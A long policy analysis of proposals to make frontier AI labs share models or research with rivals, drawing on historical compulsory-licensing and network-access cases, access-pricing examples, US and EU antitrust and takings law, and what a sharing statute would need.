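### Patents without know-how

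The American chemical firms were slow to make use of what they had received, and the full effect on their patenting took eight to nine years to appear. German companies had left important details out of their patents. BASF, for example, withheld critical information about the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia, and American firms spent nearly a decade reproducing it. During a court case in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from a confiscated patent and failed.

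Firms seem to have learned mainly by making the products themselves. The licenses that the chemical company Du Pont received affected its patenting about four times as much as licenses that went to other firms.

Bell avoided much of this delay when it shared the transistor. In April 1952, during the antitrust case, it held a nine-day symposium that taught more than 100 people from almost 40 companies how transistors worked and how to manufacture them. Over 30 companies then bought licenses, each paying $25,000 in advance toward future royalties. Bell did this voluntarily, though contemporaries thought it wanted to placate the government. Its engineers also hoped to learn from other companies' improvements.

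*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) matched 72 of the transistor patents with similar patents from other companies. After the symposium, yearly citations to the transistor patents rose by an amount equal to about 130% of the comparison group's average. They rose right away and did not rise further when the 1956 decree cut the royalties to zero. A royalty of a few percent apparently did little to deter companies once they could license the technology on standard terms and learn how to use it.

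The study can't fully separate the value of the license from the value of the training. Companies that attended the symposium had the largest proportional increase in inventions, but companies that stayed away accounted for most of the total increase. Because the transistor was so important, no other patent is a very good comparison. Nagler and colleagues therefore also compared different uses of the same transistor patents, and got a similar result.

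They could not tell whether the licenses led to inventions that nobody would otherwise have made or only led to inventions sooner. That is a serious limitation for economic history, but it matters less for the pace of AI, because people who want to slow AI down worry about how soon the inventions come.

A rule requiring labs to publish their research could work quickly or slowly, depending on how much they explained. If a lab published only what the law required, the result might resemble a German chemical patent, with details missing that rivals needed. But the big AI labs already employ people who know how to train frontier models, so they would need less help than American chemists did in 1919, and even less to use a shared model.

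### Did the companies that had to share stop inventing?

According to estimates in the 2017 paper, Bell's own inventions based on the patents it had to give away fell by about a third. Other companies had always produced many more of these inventions, and theirs rose by 17%, so the total still rose by about 13%. The estimate for the total is less certain than the one for other companies.

Bell's research as a whole kept growing, with Bell Labs' staff rising from about 10,000 in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960 and 15,000 in 1965. Bell had only slightly fewer new patents than it would have had if its patenting had grown in line with that of other established companies in the same fields. The subject of its research changed more, because Bell could no longer enter other industries and so concentrated on telecommunications. That restriction, rather than the free licenses, may also explain much of the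 drop in its follow-on inventions.

AI labs could not count on the protection that Bell had. Government regulation allowed Bell a certain return on its investment, so the company could recover research costs from its telephone customers even if competitors used the results. It could still charge royalties on new patents. A lab that depends on being ahead to win customers would have more reason than Bell to cut back on research.

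The German chemical companies had no such guarantee, yet they increased their patenting after losing their American patents. *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015) covers 79,591 chemical patents in Germany with application dates between 1900 and 1930. After 1918, German inventors applied for about three additional patents a year in each field where American firms had taken licenses, compared with other fields, an increase of 28%.

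Some of the additional patents were probably of little value and meant mainly to block competitors. But owners had to pay rising fees to keep a patent in Germany, and the number of patents kept for at least five years still rose by 17%. The 50 companies whose patents the Americans had licensed also patented more in the affected fields, with an increase of 91% relative to their earlier average, compared with other German firms.

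Baten and colleagues think the threat of new competitors pushed German inventors to invent more, because the increase was largest in fields that had little competition before. This fits the British evidence that more competition encourages innovation up to a point. The leading AI labs already compete hard, so they may have passed that point.

There are also reasons to doubt that an AI lab would react as the German companies did. The licenses applied only to American patents, so companies such as Bayer and BASF could still profit from their patents in Germany. Patenting may already have begun to grow slightly faster in the licensed fields before 1918. But many of those fields, such as dyes and explosives, had too much factory capacity after the war. That should have discouraged new research, so the true effect of licensing may have been larger than the estimate.

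A small amount of evidence comes from American drug companies that had to license patents in the 1980s and 1990s, usually as a condition of a merger. Friedman's *Compulsory Licensing* describes a talk by a researcher who found six such cases. Patent applications visibly fell afterward in only one. She considered this weak evidence against the common belief that compulsory licenses reduce innovation, but Friedman thought the sample was too small and the data too noisy to support a conclusion either way. A company that accepts a license to get a merger approved has decided that the merger is still worthwhile, so these cases probably exclude the licenses that would have hurt companies most.

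### Renting a rival's telephone network

European telephone rules gave rivals access to a network rather than a patent. A new company could rent lines from the former monopoly to reach its own customers, while the former monopoly still owned, maintained and upgraded the network. Regulators hoped newcomers would rent at first, then build their own networks once they had enough customers.

In *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, Grajek and Röller (2012) studied more than 70 fixed-line operators in 20 countries over ten years and found that access rules reduced investment, both by individual companies and by the industry as a whole. The likely reason is that companies are slower to pay for lines that they can rent from competitors or must rent to them. Sharing an AI model creates the same free-riding problem.

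Investment may also affect regulation. Regulators might, for instance, require more access in countries where companies are investing little, which could make the rules look harmful when they are not. *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* allows for such effects and finds the opposite pattern, with regulators requiring more access when the former monopolies invested more. A company that expects this has a reason to hold back investment before any stricter rule exists.

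Grajek and Röller disclosed in slides from 2011 that Deutsche Telekom, a former monopoly that had to rent its lines to competitors, had initiated and supported their study. This was a conflict of interest because the company stood to benefit from the result, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

Other research on broadband has more mixed results. Bouckaert and colleagues (2010) found that competition based on rented access held back the spread of broadband in wealthy countries, whereas competition between separate networks helped. Lee and colleagues (2011) found that access rules made broadband spread faster. Both studies measured subscriptions rather than investment. Cheaper rented lines can bring more people online while discouraging companies from building new ones, so these findings don't necessarily contradict Grajek and Röller.

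Telephone companies also had to decide whether to replace copper lines with faster fiber. *Speeding Up the Internet* (Briglauer, Cambini and Grajek, 2018) examines how access rules for copper and fiber networks together affect that decision. AI labs could face a similar choice between an existing model and its successor. If rivals can use the existing model cheaply, a lab will gain less from building a somewhat better one. The new model will give the lab less of an advantage if it must be shared too, and rivals will have less reason to pay for it if it need not be.

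The telephone evidence supports the prediction that labs would invest less if they had to share each new model with their rivals. It is much weaker evidence on whether AI would advance more slowly, because an AI lab can use a rival's model to improve its own, while a telephone company can't use a rented line to design a better network. The drop in investment might also be smaller than in telecommunications if labs could use rivals' models only for research, since a rival's model then couldn't completely replace a lab's own.

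### When rivals agree to share

Companies sometimes share patents by agreement through a patent pool, in which several owners combine their patents, use them jointly and license them to outsiders as a package. The first American pool, the Sewing Machine Combination, lasted from 1856 to 1877. In *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, Lampe and Moser (2010) found that patenting slowed during the pool, particularly among its members, and picked up again after it ended. Improvements in the machines' speed, measured in stitches per minute, followed a similar pattern. In later work on 20 American industries in the 1930s, they found that patenting also fell after companies formed pools, mainly when the pools combined competing technologies.

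A rule that made only the four or five leading AI labs share with one another might slow them down in the same way, which supporters of a slower race would welcome. But a patent pool can also weaken competition from outsiders, who have to pay its members or work around their patents. The slowdown would then leave the public with higher prices or worse products.

The sewing-machine companies joined their pool because they expected to profit from it. AI labs under a mandatory rule could not choose their partners or set the terms, so they would find it harder to use the arrangement against outsiders. They might also resist it more, but a voluntary pool offers no evidence about that.

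### Google's search data

A US court order would make Google, which owns a frontier AI lab, share search data and results with its competitors, although the order does not cover AI models. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had an illegal monopoly in general search and search text advertising. He decided on remedies in September 2025 and issued the final judgment that December. Google must give "qualified competitors" data from its web index and data about how people use its search engine (Sharma, 2026, *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work Even if Company Stays on Top*). It must also supply them with search results and ads to show their own users.

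Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* explains that a company can qualify as one of these competitors by showing that it will use the benefits to compete with Google in search or AI. Another frontier lab might therefore be able to get Google's data.

Data about searches would help a rival build its own search engine. Ready-made results would let it offer a good search engine without building one, and those results would improve whenever Google improved its own engine. Sharing results is close to giving rivals access to an AI model.

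The duty lasts six years, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six-year search remedies*. A technical committee has a large role in working out details that were left for later, including how often Google must provide user data, what the licenses will contain and which competitors qualify. Google may object to the committee's recommendations in court, according to a filing published by the US Department of Justice (2026). By May 1, the two sides were disputing how to fit these provisions together.

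Google asked the court to suspend the sharing provisions during its appeal. Mehta refused on May 7 because the sharing was "still months away" and nobody could yet point to specific harm, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). He left Google free to ask again. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has also told him the government's plans for carrying out the order go beyond what he intended.

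Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the finding that it is a monopolist. The government considers the remedies too weak and wants to stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The court had not scheduled oral argument when the government filed its final brief on October 21. The two sides had jointly asked for a date as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

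It is too early to measure how sharing affects Google's investment or its competitors, because in May 2026, 21 months after Mehta's ruling against Google, the sharing was still months away. AI labs go through several generations of models in 21 months. If a sharing rule for AI left the main terms to later negotiation, it could easily apply only to outdated models for its first years.

### Sharing once or sharing every time

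Suppose a research project costs a lab $10 billion. The results would earn it $15 billion if it kept them to itself, but only $8 billion if its rivals could use them too. If the government orders the lab to share the results of a finished project, the lab earns $7 billion less. It still has good reason to start the next project, because it expects to keep those results to itself. If the order also covers future projects, the next one would lose $2 billion, so the lab won't start it.

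A one-time order can discourage research too, if companies expect another one. With these numbers, the lab would still start the next project unless it thought the chance of having to share it was above 71%.

The best evidence that forced sharing increases invention comes from one-time orders. The German companies lost existing patents during an unusual war and soon resumed patenting in the United States. Bell's free licenses covered only patents issued before the decree. In both cases the research was already done, so the order could not discourage it.

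Bell's continuing duty was mild. It had to license its later patents to anyone, but it could charge reasonable royalties, and it charged about as much as before. The continued growth of Bell Labs suggests that a company can keep expanding its research when it has to license its technology to everyone at a good price, at least if regulators also protect its profits. Bell's case doesn't show what a company would do if it had to give every new invention away.

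Bell seems to have known roughly what the settlement would say by the first half of 1955 at the latest, and its pending patents began to be granted more slowly than those of other companies. Watzinger and colleagues think Bell was delaying them past the cutoff date so that it could charge royalties on them.

A one-time order to share AI technology would also do little for the recipients after a while. An American patent lasted 17 years in Bell's time, so a free license could remain useful for a decade. The leading AI labs in 2026 are only a few months apart. A rival that received today's best internal model, but had no right to the next one, would probably have its own equally good model before long. Serious proposals to weaken the AI race therefore have to cover future models, and the most encouraging historical results apply least to those proposals.

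### The closest case for each kind of AI sharing

No earlier case combines a continuing duty, a technology that helps to build its own successor and a possible catastrophe. Each kind of AI sharing does resemble some case in the way that matters most for its effects:

| What labs would share | Closest case | Why it is close | Where it differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of each new internal model, with rival labs | European telephone networks | Rivals keep using something that the owner maintains and improves | A telephone line does not help a rival build a better network |
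| Research findings and methods | Bell's transistor licenses and training | Many companies learn both the technology and how to use it | Bell shared one technology, by choice, and charged for it |
| Weights of an existing model | Bell's free patents of 1956 | The owner gives up control of something it has already made | Anyone with enough chips can run a model at once, while a patent still has to become a product |
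| Models or findings, among the leading labs only | The sewing-machine pool | A few strong competitors use one another's technology | The members joined voluntarily and could charge outsiders |

Internal model transparency belongs in the first row, so the telephone evidence is the best historical reason to expect it to reduce investment, despite doubts about the main study's funding. The Bell and German cases are better evidence about the recipients. They suggest that companies with little access now would gain more than those that already have good technology, as long as the companies with little access have the skills and equipment to use what they get.

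Total research transparency fits the second row, but it would go much further than what Bell had to do. Bell taught other companies about the transistor but could still patent the new versions it went on to invent. Under total transparency, a lab would have to publish its later inventions too. If Bell's weaker duty produced such a large jump in use, total transparency would probably spread AI methods at least as fast. There is no comparable evidence from the transistor on whether anyone would still pay for the next discovery.

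None of these cases closely matches Kokotajlo's equal-access rule or Patel's public-deployment condition. Both proposals would give the public a finished product, whereas Bell, the German companies and the European telephone companies had to help other businesses. Google's duty to supply search results is perhaps the nearest case, since people would use Google's latest search engine through someone else's website. But Google already offers that search engine to everyone, and its engineers gain no head start in research by using it before the public does.

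## What would a price on access do, and could the law compel a sale?

Bell charged royalties for the transistor and European telephone companies charged rent for their lines, but most proposals for AI sharing don't specify a price for access. If rivals pay only the cost of running a model, its owner loses much of the reward for being ahead. If they must also compensate the owner for its lost lead, the owner has as much reason to race as before.

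### Customers, but not competitors

Labs sell access to their public models to almost anyone, but they restrict what customers can use them for. Anthropic's commercial terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms of service, forbid customers to use the service "to build a competing product or service", to train competing models, or to help anyone else do so. Anthropic's terms for schools contain the same ban. OpenAI and Google have similar clauses, though theirs focus on competing models. Anthropic's clause exempts uses the company has expressly approved, so a rival could in principle negotiate a license.

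A ban protects the owner from the harm that a stronger rival can do, which the list price does not account for. A hospital and a rival lab pay the same amount per token, which covers only the cost of service and a profit margin.

Anthropic enforced its ban against OpenAI on August 1, 2025. Anthropic's spokesperson said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code before GPT-5's launch, in "direct violation" of the terms (Crouse 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). OpenAI replied that it had only been testing Claude against its own models, which it called standard industry practice. OpenAI had built Claude into its internal tools, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. Both companies may have been partly right, because a lab can use the same connection to test a rival's coding model and to have it write code.

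Two months earlier, Anthropic had cut off Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, after reports that OpenAI would buy it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of compute. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, another company bought Windsurf, and Windsurf regained access to Claude. The likely owner therefore seems to have mattered more than the compute shortage.

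That same summer, the two labs gave each other access to their public models, with some safeguards relaxed, so that each could run its own safety tests. They published the results in late August. Anthropic also said it would keep allowing OpenAI to use Claude for benchmarks and safety evaluations. Each lab gave up very little of its lead through these arrangements. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the labs may have left out unreleased models for fear of attracting antitrust regulators. The labs also had an ordinary commercial reason to keep those models from each other.

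### Three prices for the same model

Suppose it costs a leading lab $10 million a month to serve its internal model to a rival. Keeping the model to itself is worth $90 million a month for a year, because a rival with the same tool would win some of its customers and narrow its research lead. Sales to ordinary customers will cover all but $800 million of what the lab spent on the model.

| Arrangement | Price per month | Owner's monthly gain, after service costs | Owner's result after a year |
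|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | None | $90 million | $280 million profit |
| Cost of service | $10 million | $0 | $800 million loss |
| A "reasonable" royalty of, say, $40 million | $40 million | $30 million | $440 million loss |
| Cost of service plus lost profit | $100 million | $90 million | $280 million profit |

At $100 million a month, the owner doesn't care whether the rival buys, and it has the same reason to invest as it would without sharing. Economists call pricing at this level the efficient component pricing rule. The owner breaks even at about $77 million. At $10 million, it would not have spent the extra $800 million, and would still build a model for its customers and its own researchers, but a less ambitious one.

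The word "reasonable" doesn't settle where in this range a royalty should fall. In patent cases, American courts often ask what a willing owner and a willing user would have agreed on. If access is worth $150 million a month to the rival, the two would settle somewhere between $100 million and $150 million. If it is worth $60 million, they would never have made a deal, so this test gives no price. A regulator could instead look at customary rates, such as the 1% to 6% of sales that Bell used to charge. But a rival that uses a model only for research has no sales from it to take a percentage of.

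The right price depends on the rule's purpose. Someone who wants more labs to have good tools, without discouraging anyone from building them, should prefer $100 million. That price would do little to slow a race, because the leader would still be paid in full for the advantage that made racing worthwhile. A rival that values access at only $60 million would not buy at that price. Supporters of internal model transparency want labs to invest less in shared tools, so they need a price near the cost of service.

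In 1994, the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, accepted that the country's main telephone company could charge a competitor for the profit it lost by giving that competitor access to its network. Two years later, the US Federal Communications Commission instead based access prices on what an efficient network would cost to run. The Supreme Court upheld that method in 2002.

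Neither price would be easy to calculate for an AI model. Only the owner has good information about what its lead is worth, and it would gain by exaggerating. The cost of service is also uncertain when chips are scarce. If the chips that serve a rival would otherwise have earned $25 million a month from other customers, a monthly price of $10 million leaves the owner $15 million short, not counting the value of its lost lead.

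### When would a leader agree to sell?

A voluntary sale makes sense only if the buyer gains more than the seller loses. When two labs compete for one prize, every percentage point the follower adds to its chance of winning comes from the leader, so no surplus is left to pay for the service. With a third lab competing, some of the follower's gain can come from that lab instead, which can leave a surplus.

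By Gan's formula for the odds of winning, a leader three months ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 38.5% chance of the prize, and each rival has 30.7%. If the leader sells access to one rival and this brings the buyer level with the leader, they each have 35.7% and the third lab has 28.5%. The leader loses 2.8 percentage points, the buyer gains 5.0, and the third lab loses 2.2 without being paid. If the prize is worth $100 billion, the leader and the buyer are both better off at any price between $2.8 billion and $5 billion, ignoring service costs.

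The leader could earn more by holding an auction. Each rival would know that if it lost, the other would get the model. Winning would therefore be worth the difference between 35.7% and 28.5%, or $7.2 billion. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, a 1996 paper by the economists Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, shows that in sales of this kind a seller can sometimes do best by keeping the item and collecting payments from bidders who are afraid of each other.

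After the first sale, the leader could profit from selling to the third lab too, because that lab would gain 4.8 points by catching up while the leader would lose 2.4. The first buyer would also lose 2.4, so it would want an exclusive contract and would pay extra for it. A free market in access could easily produce two allied leaders instead of spreading good tools more widely.

If these figures were realistic, labs would probably be selling to each other already. A lead may be worth more than the formula implies, especially if the leading lab's models improve its research and so extend the lead. Sellers also worry that a buyer will distill the model, and access alone might not let the buyer catch up. The figures also leave out the extra danger from a second lab at the frontier.

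A follower could pay the leader for access in compute instead of cash, but that doesn't make a bad deal worthwhile. If access costs the leader $100 million a month and is worth $95 million to the follower, the two do better to trade chips for cash and not share the model. Paying in compute can make an agreement more durable, though, because a leader that depends on the follower's chips will hesitate to cut off access, and the follower will hesitate to take the chips back.

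Microsoft and OpenAI have had an arrangement of this kind. Microsoft financed OpenAI and supplied much of its compute. Under terms announced in October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and to its confidential research methods, including models meant only for internal use, until 2030 at the latest. Microsoft also trains its own models, so OpenAI was sharing capabilities with a potential competitor. But the partnership began when OpenAI badly needed money and chips and Microsoft was not much of a rival in building models. A leader that can raise $81 billion from a share sale has less need for such a bargain.

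Developers also have less reason to open their models voluntarily as the models improve. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a developer that decides how open to make a general model, which another company then adapts for a particular field, with the two sharing the revenue. If the model is weak, the developer often chooses partial openness because it needs the other company's improvements to attract users. A developer with a strong model tends to close it completely, even if openness would help its reputation, because the model sells well without those improvements. A "closed" model in this analysis can still be sold through an interface, so the result applies more to sharing weights than to selling access.

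### If the owner sets its own fee

A law could require openness and leave the fee to the owner. In the pricing model of Xu and colleagues, where a customer that has gained experience with a model is more likely to stay, the owner chooses between three strategies, depending on how quickly that experience builds up:

- If experience builds slowly, it charges a high fee and opens the model fully, accepting that the customer will later switch to a competitor.
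- If experience builds somewhat faster, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness, so that switching is harder.
- If experience builds fast, it charges a low fee and allows more openness, because a customer with enough experience will stay anyway.

A full-openness mandate pushes the owner in the last case to the high fee. Under the paper's formulas, with the values behind its policy charts and a learning strength of 0.25, the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5. The mandate reduces the customer's work on adapting the model from 5.1 to 3.1 in the first period, but increases it from 12.9 to 14.1 in the second, when the competitor's model is easier to adopt. Total welfare rises by 6%. With a learning strength of 0.26, the same mandate lowers welfare by 3%.

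In this example, the harm appears only when learning strength is near 0.267, the top of the range the paper covers. The example is therefore a good argument for regulating the fee along with openness, but only weak grounds for opposing openness in general.

Subsidies can go wrong in a similar way. If the government pays part of the fee, the owner sometimes raises it by more than the subsidy and also makes the AI model less open, which leaves the customer worse off. A government that helped smaller labs pay for access would run this risk unless it also capped the price. The customer in this economic model is not a rival lab, though. A rival might be more likely to leave, and helping it might be more dangerous for the owner.

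### Could a court order a sale?

Existing American law probably does not require a lab to sell to a rival. The Supreme Court's main decision on the question is *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A 1996 law required Verizon to rent parts of its telephone network to competitors, and a competitor's customer complained that Verizon was handling competitors' orders badly to drive their customers away. The Court held that the alleged conduct did not violate antitrust law. It reasoned that forced sharing can discourage investment and make collusion easier, and that judges are badly placed to set prices and terms.

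The Court allowed for exceptions but treated *Aspen Skiing* (1985) as close to the limit. In that case, the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at full retail price. A jury could conclude that it was giving up profitable sales to hurt a competitor.

Anthropic's treatment of OpenAI looks a little like that, since it stopped serving a rival that was paying for access. But the ski company was a monopolist, while Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly overtaken each other. Anthropic could also point to a breach of contract. A claim for access to an internal model would be weaker still, because no lab sells its internal models, and in *Trinko* the Court stressed that Verizon did not otherwise sell the disputed services to the public.

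Some lower courts have recognized a duty to share an "essential facility". Under a test an appeals court set out in 1983, the plaintiff must show that a monopolist controls the facility, that a competitor cannot reasonably duplicate it, and that the monopolist refused access it could have provided. The Supreme Court neither accepted nor rejected the doctrine in *Trinko*. A rival lab would struggle to show that it cannot reasonably duplicate a frontier model while the best open-weight models are only months behind. That could change if one lab got far ahead.

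Courts have more power over a company that has already broken antitrust law, which is why a judge could order Google to share search data. A lab does not break the law just by building a better model, so courts have less power to make it share.

European law is somewhat more open to forced sharing, but it also applies only to dominant companies. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger one's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice said that a refusal is abusive only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable. For intellectual property, the court has also asked whether the refusal blocks a new product that customers want. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, it dropped the indispensability requirement for platforms built for outside developers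 to use. That decision might cover access to a dominant lab's public interface, but probably not access to a model that only the lab's employees use.

The EU has also compelled sales through legislation. Its Digital Markets Act requires Google to offer rival search engines its search data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The EU could create a similar duty for AI models without proving that any lab had abused a dominant position.

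### Trade secrets and compensation

A lab's training methods and weights are trade secrets as long as the lab takes reasonable steps to protect them and they are valuable because others don't know them. Labs would have a much stronger legal complaint against total research transparency than against a duty to sell access, because transparency would permanently destroy many of these secrets, while selling access would leave most of them intact.

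Any claim by labs forced to sell access would be against the government. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. The Environmental Protection Agency had used Monsanto's data to evaluate competitors' pesticides. The Court held that this could be a taking where the government had promised to keep the data confidential, but not where Monsanto had submitted the data under a law that already let competitors rely on it.

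A sharing rule would therefore be on firmer ground if it applied only to models trained after Congress passed it. Even then, *Monsanto* might not protect it. The company had given up its data in exchange for permission to sell a pesticide, but a lab that uses a model on its own premises currently asks the government for nothing. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Court refused to treat the ordinary right to sell a product as a special benefit that the government can trade for property. In 2002, a federal appeals court also struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made public the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

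A taking is legal if the government pays for it, so a court would be more likely to award money than to block a federal rule. The amount depends on the access price, and the price that would do most to slow the race is also the one most likely to lead to a claim for compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Court said that the value of secret data lay in the competitive advantage it gave its owner, which in the example above is worth $90 million a month. If a law set the price at $10 million, the lab could demand the other $90 million from the government, or about $1.1 billion over a year for one model and one rival.

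The government would answer that the rule was ordinary regulation, like a limit on what a power company may charge. Courts give regulators a lot of room to set such prices, but they expect the company to earn a fair return. Unlike a utility, whose customers usually can't leave, an AI lab could lose its customers, so it could argue that a price based on cost alone leaves it no way to recover its research spending.

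### When labs share by agreement

Labs that share voluntarily to avoid a mandate face a different legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price fixing. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Ordinary licenses usually fall under this more lenient test because they let more companies use a technology.

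However, a license meant to make competitors invest less is harder to defend under antitrust law. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce air pollution. The alleged scheme included an agreement to share pollution-control patents without royalties, which left each company little to gain from developing the equipment first. The companies settled that year. If AI labs agreed to share their research tools for free and said this would slow the race, they would be describing much the same plan.

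OpenAI's charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that is close to building artificial general intelligence. Felstead points out that OpenAI might be able to decide by itself to stop competing, but that it would need the rival's consent to assist. A court could then view the arrangement as an agreement to restrict output.

Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over alleged coordination on an AI slowdown, in *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on September 18 (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's September essay as an offer, and they treat Altman's reply two days later, in which he said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption, as part of the acceptance. The day after Altman's reply, OpenAI's policy chief said the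 company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want triple damages, and they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the labs' sincerity in asking for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later dismissed their request for exemptions as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

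Existing law may give labs more room to cooperate on safety than they think. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several legal routes offer different degrees of protection for joint safety work. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a federal law, guarantees that courts will judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. It could suit labs that want to run experiments together, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. Just Security warns that these reviews often take months, which may be as long as a lead in AI lasts.

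Most of the antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose a special exemption for safety cooperation, though many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One cites a 1978 Supreme Court decision against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to consider that defense. Agency guidance would not overturn that precedent or stop private lawsuits like *Buist*.

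A law that required each lab to sell access would avoid much of this trouble, because a lab that obeys the law doesn't need an agreement with its competitors. The labs would still risk antitrust liability if they used their dealings to agree on anything else, such as release dates or prices for customers.

### What would a statute have to provide?

Congress would first have to specify which labs must sell, which models they must offer, which labs may buy, and when access starts. It would also have to override the contract terms that ban competing use, at least for research. It could keep the bans on resale and distillation, since a buyer that copied the model would no longer need to pay for it.

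A duty to sell would achieve little unless the law also set a quantity. A lab might offer a fair price per token but reserve so few chips for its rivals that they could hardly use the model. The statute could entitle each buyer to a fixed share of the compute that the lab's own researchers use with the model, but it would also have to control the price.

American pesticide law has a way to set the price. After an initial period of exclusive use, a company can rely on a competitor's safety data if it offers to pay. If the two can't agree on the amount, an arbitrator decides. An owner that refuses to take part loses its right to payment, and a user that refuses can lose its permission to sell its pesticide. The Supreme Court upheld this arbitration system in 1985.

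For AI, access would have to begin before the arbitrator decided, because the model could be out of date by then. A rival might pay a provisional $40 million a month. If the arbitrator set the price at $70 million a month six months later, the rival would owe another $180 million. The law would have to specify whether the price should compensate the owner for its lost lead. Otherwise, two arbitrators could reasonably choose $10 million and $100 million for the same model.

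Confidentiality is a problem for the buyer as well as the seller. A rival's requests to the model would contain its code, experimental results and plans, and the model's owner would normally be able to read them. Yet the owner has to monitor the requests for distillation and dangerous uses. A neutral company could run the model for rivals and do this monitoring, but it would then hold a copy of the weights, which would give thieves another target. The owner could keep the weights instead if a separate team did the monitoring under outside audit.

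The statute would also need an antitrust provision for the contacts between labs that sharing requires. The bipartisan bill of July 2026 is a partial model. According to Just Security, it would protect companies that share information, help one another or coordinate delays to address six kinds of AI security risk, including theft by hostile countries, help with weapons and loss of human control. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for that purpose. It would also have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay, and the department could still ask a court to stop the delay.

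The bill does not fit capability sharing well. It requires companies to limit their use, for other purposes, of what they receive, while internal model transparency is meant to let rivals use each other's models to compete. A sharing statute would have to protect that commercial use and forbid the labs from coordinating on anything beyond it.

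## How would labs change their releases, and could they evade the rule?

A statute can set the price, the quantity and the list of buyers, but a lab would still decide when to start using a model and how to describe that use. A tightly written rule would give many labs a reason to release models sooner. If the rule were loosely written, a lab could carry on much as before by describing its research as testing.

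### Sharing from the first day of internal use

If a lab had to give rivals access to a model from the day its own staff started using it, keeping the model from customers would do little to protect the lab's research lead. A lab that was withholding the model for that reason would start selling it. A lab that was still building filters against misuse would continue to withhold it, so the public would probably still have waited until June for a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview.

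The lab could also postpone using the model in its own research. Say every lab produces 2 units of research a month with the models they already share, and the leader is 9 units ahead, or four and a half months of work. If a new shared model raised everyone's output to 3 units a month, that lead would shrink to three months. A leader that cared mainly about staying ahead might sell the new model to customers, ban rivals from using it in research, and leave it out of its own research too. Progress would slow at every lab, as supporters of the rule hope, at least until a rival used an equally good model in its research and had to share it.

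A lab could more easily evade the rule by arranging its work so that none of it counts as internal use. Any workable rule has to let a lab train and test a model before sharing it, and both can involve real research. If one reinforcement learning task is to speed up the lab's own training code, the lab ends up with faster code and can truthfully say it was only training the model.

SB 27, a California bill from early December, defines research use in a way that a sharing rule could adopt, although the bill would impose a waiting period rather than a duty to share. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a very large developer could train the new model, evaluate it, serve it to customers and run it for safety and security during the wait. The developer could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve frontier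 architectures or training processes. A sharing rule with the same test would require a lab to share a model as soon as the model's output went into the lab's own methods, whatever the lab called the work.

### When withholding a model delays its successor

Under the public-deployment condition, a lab that withholds a model loses sales, as it does now, and also has to wait longer before using the model to build the next one. Researchers can keep using the last model that completed its 90 days, so how much the wait hurts depends on how much better the new model is.

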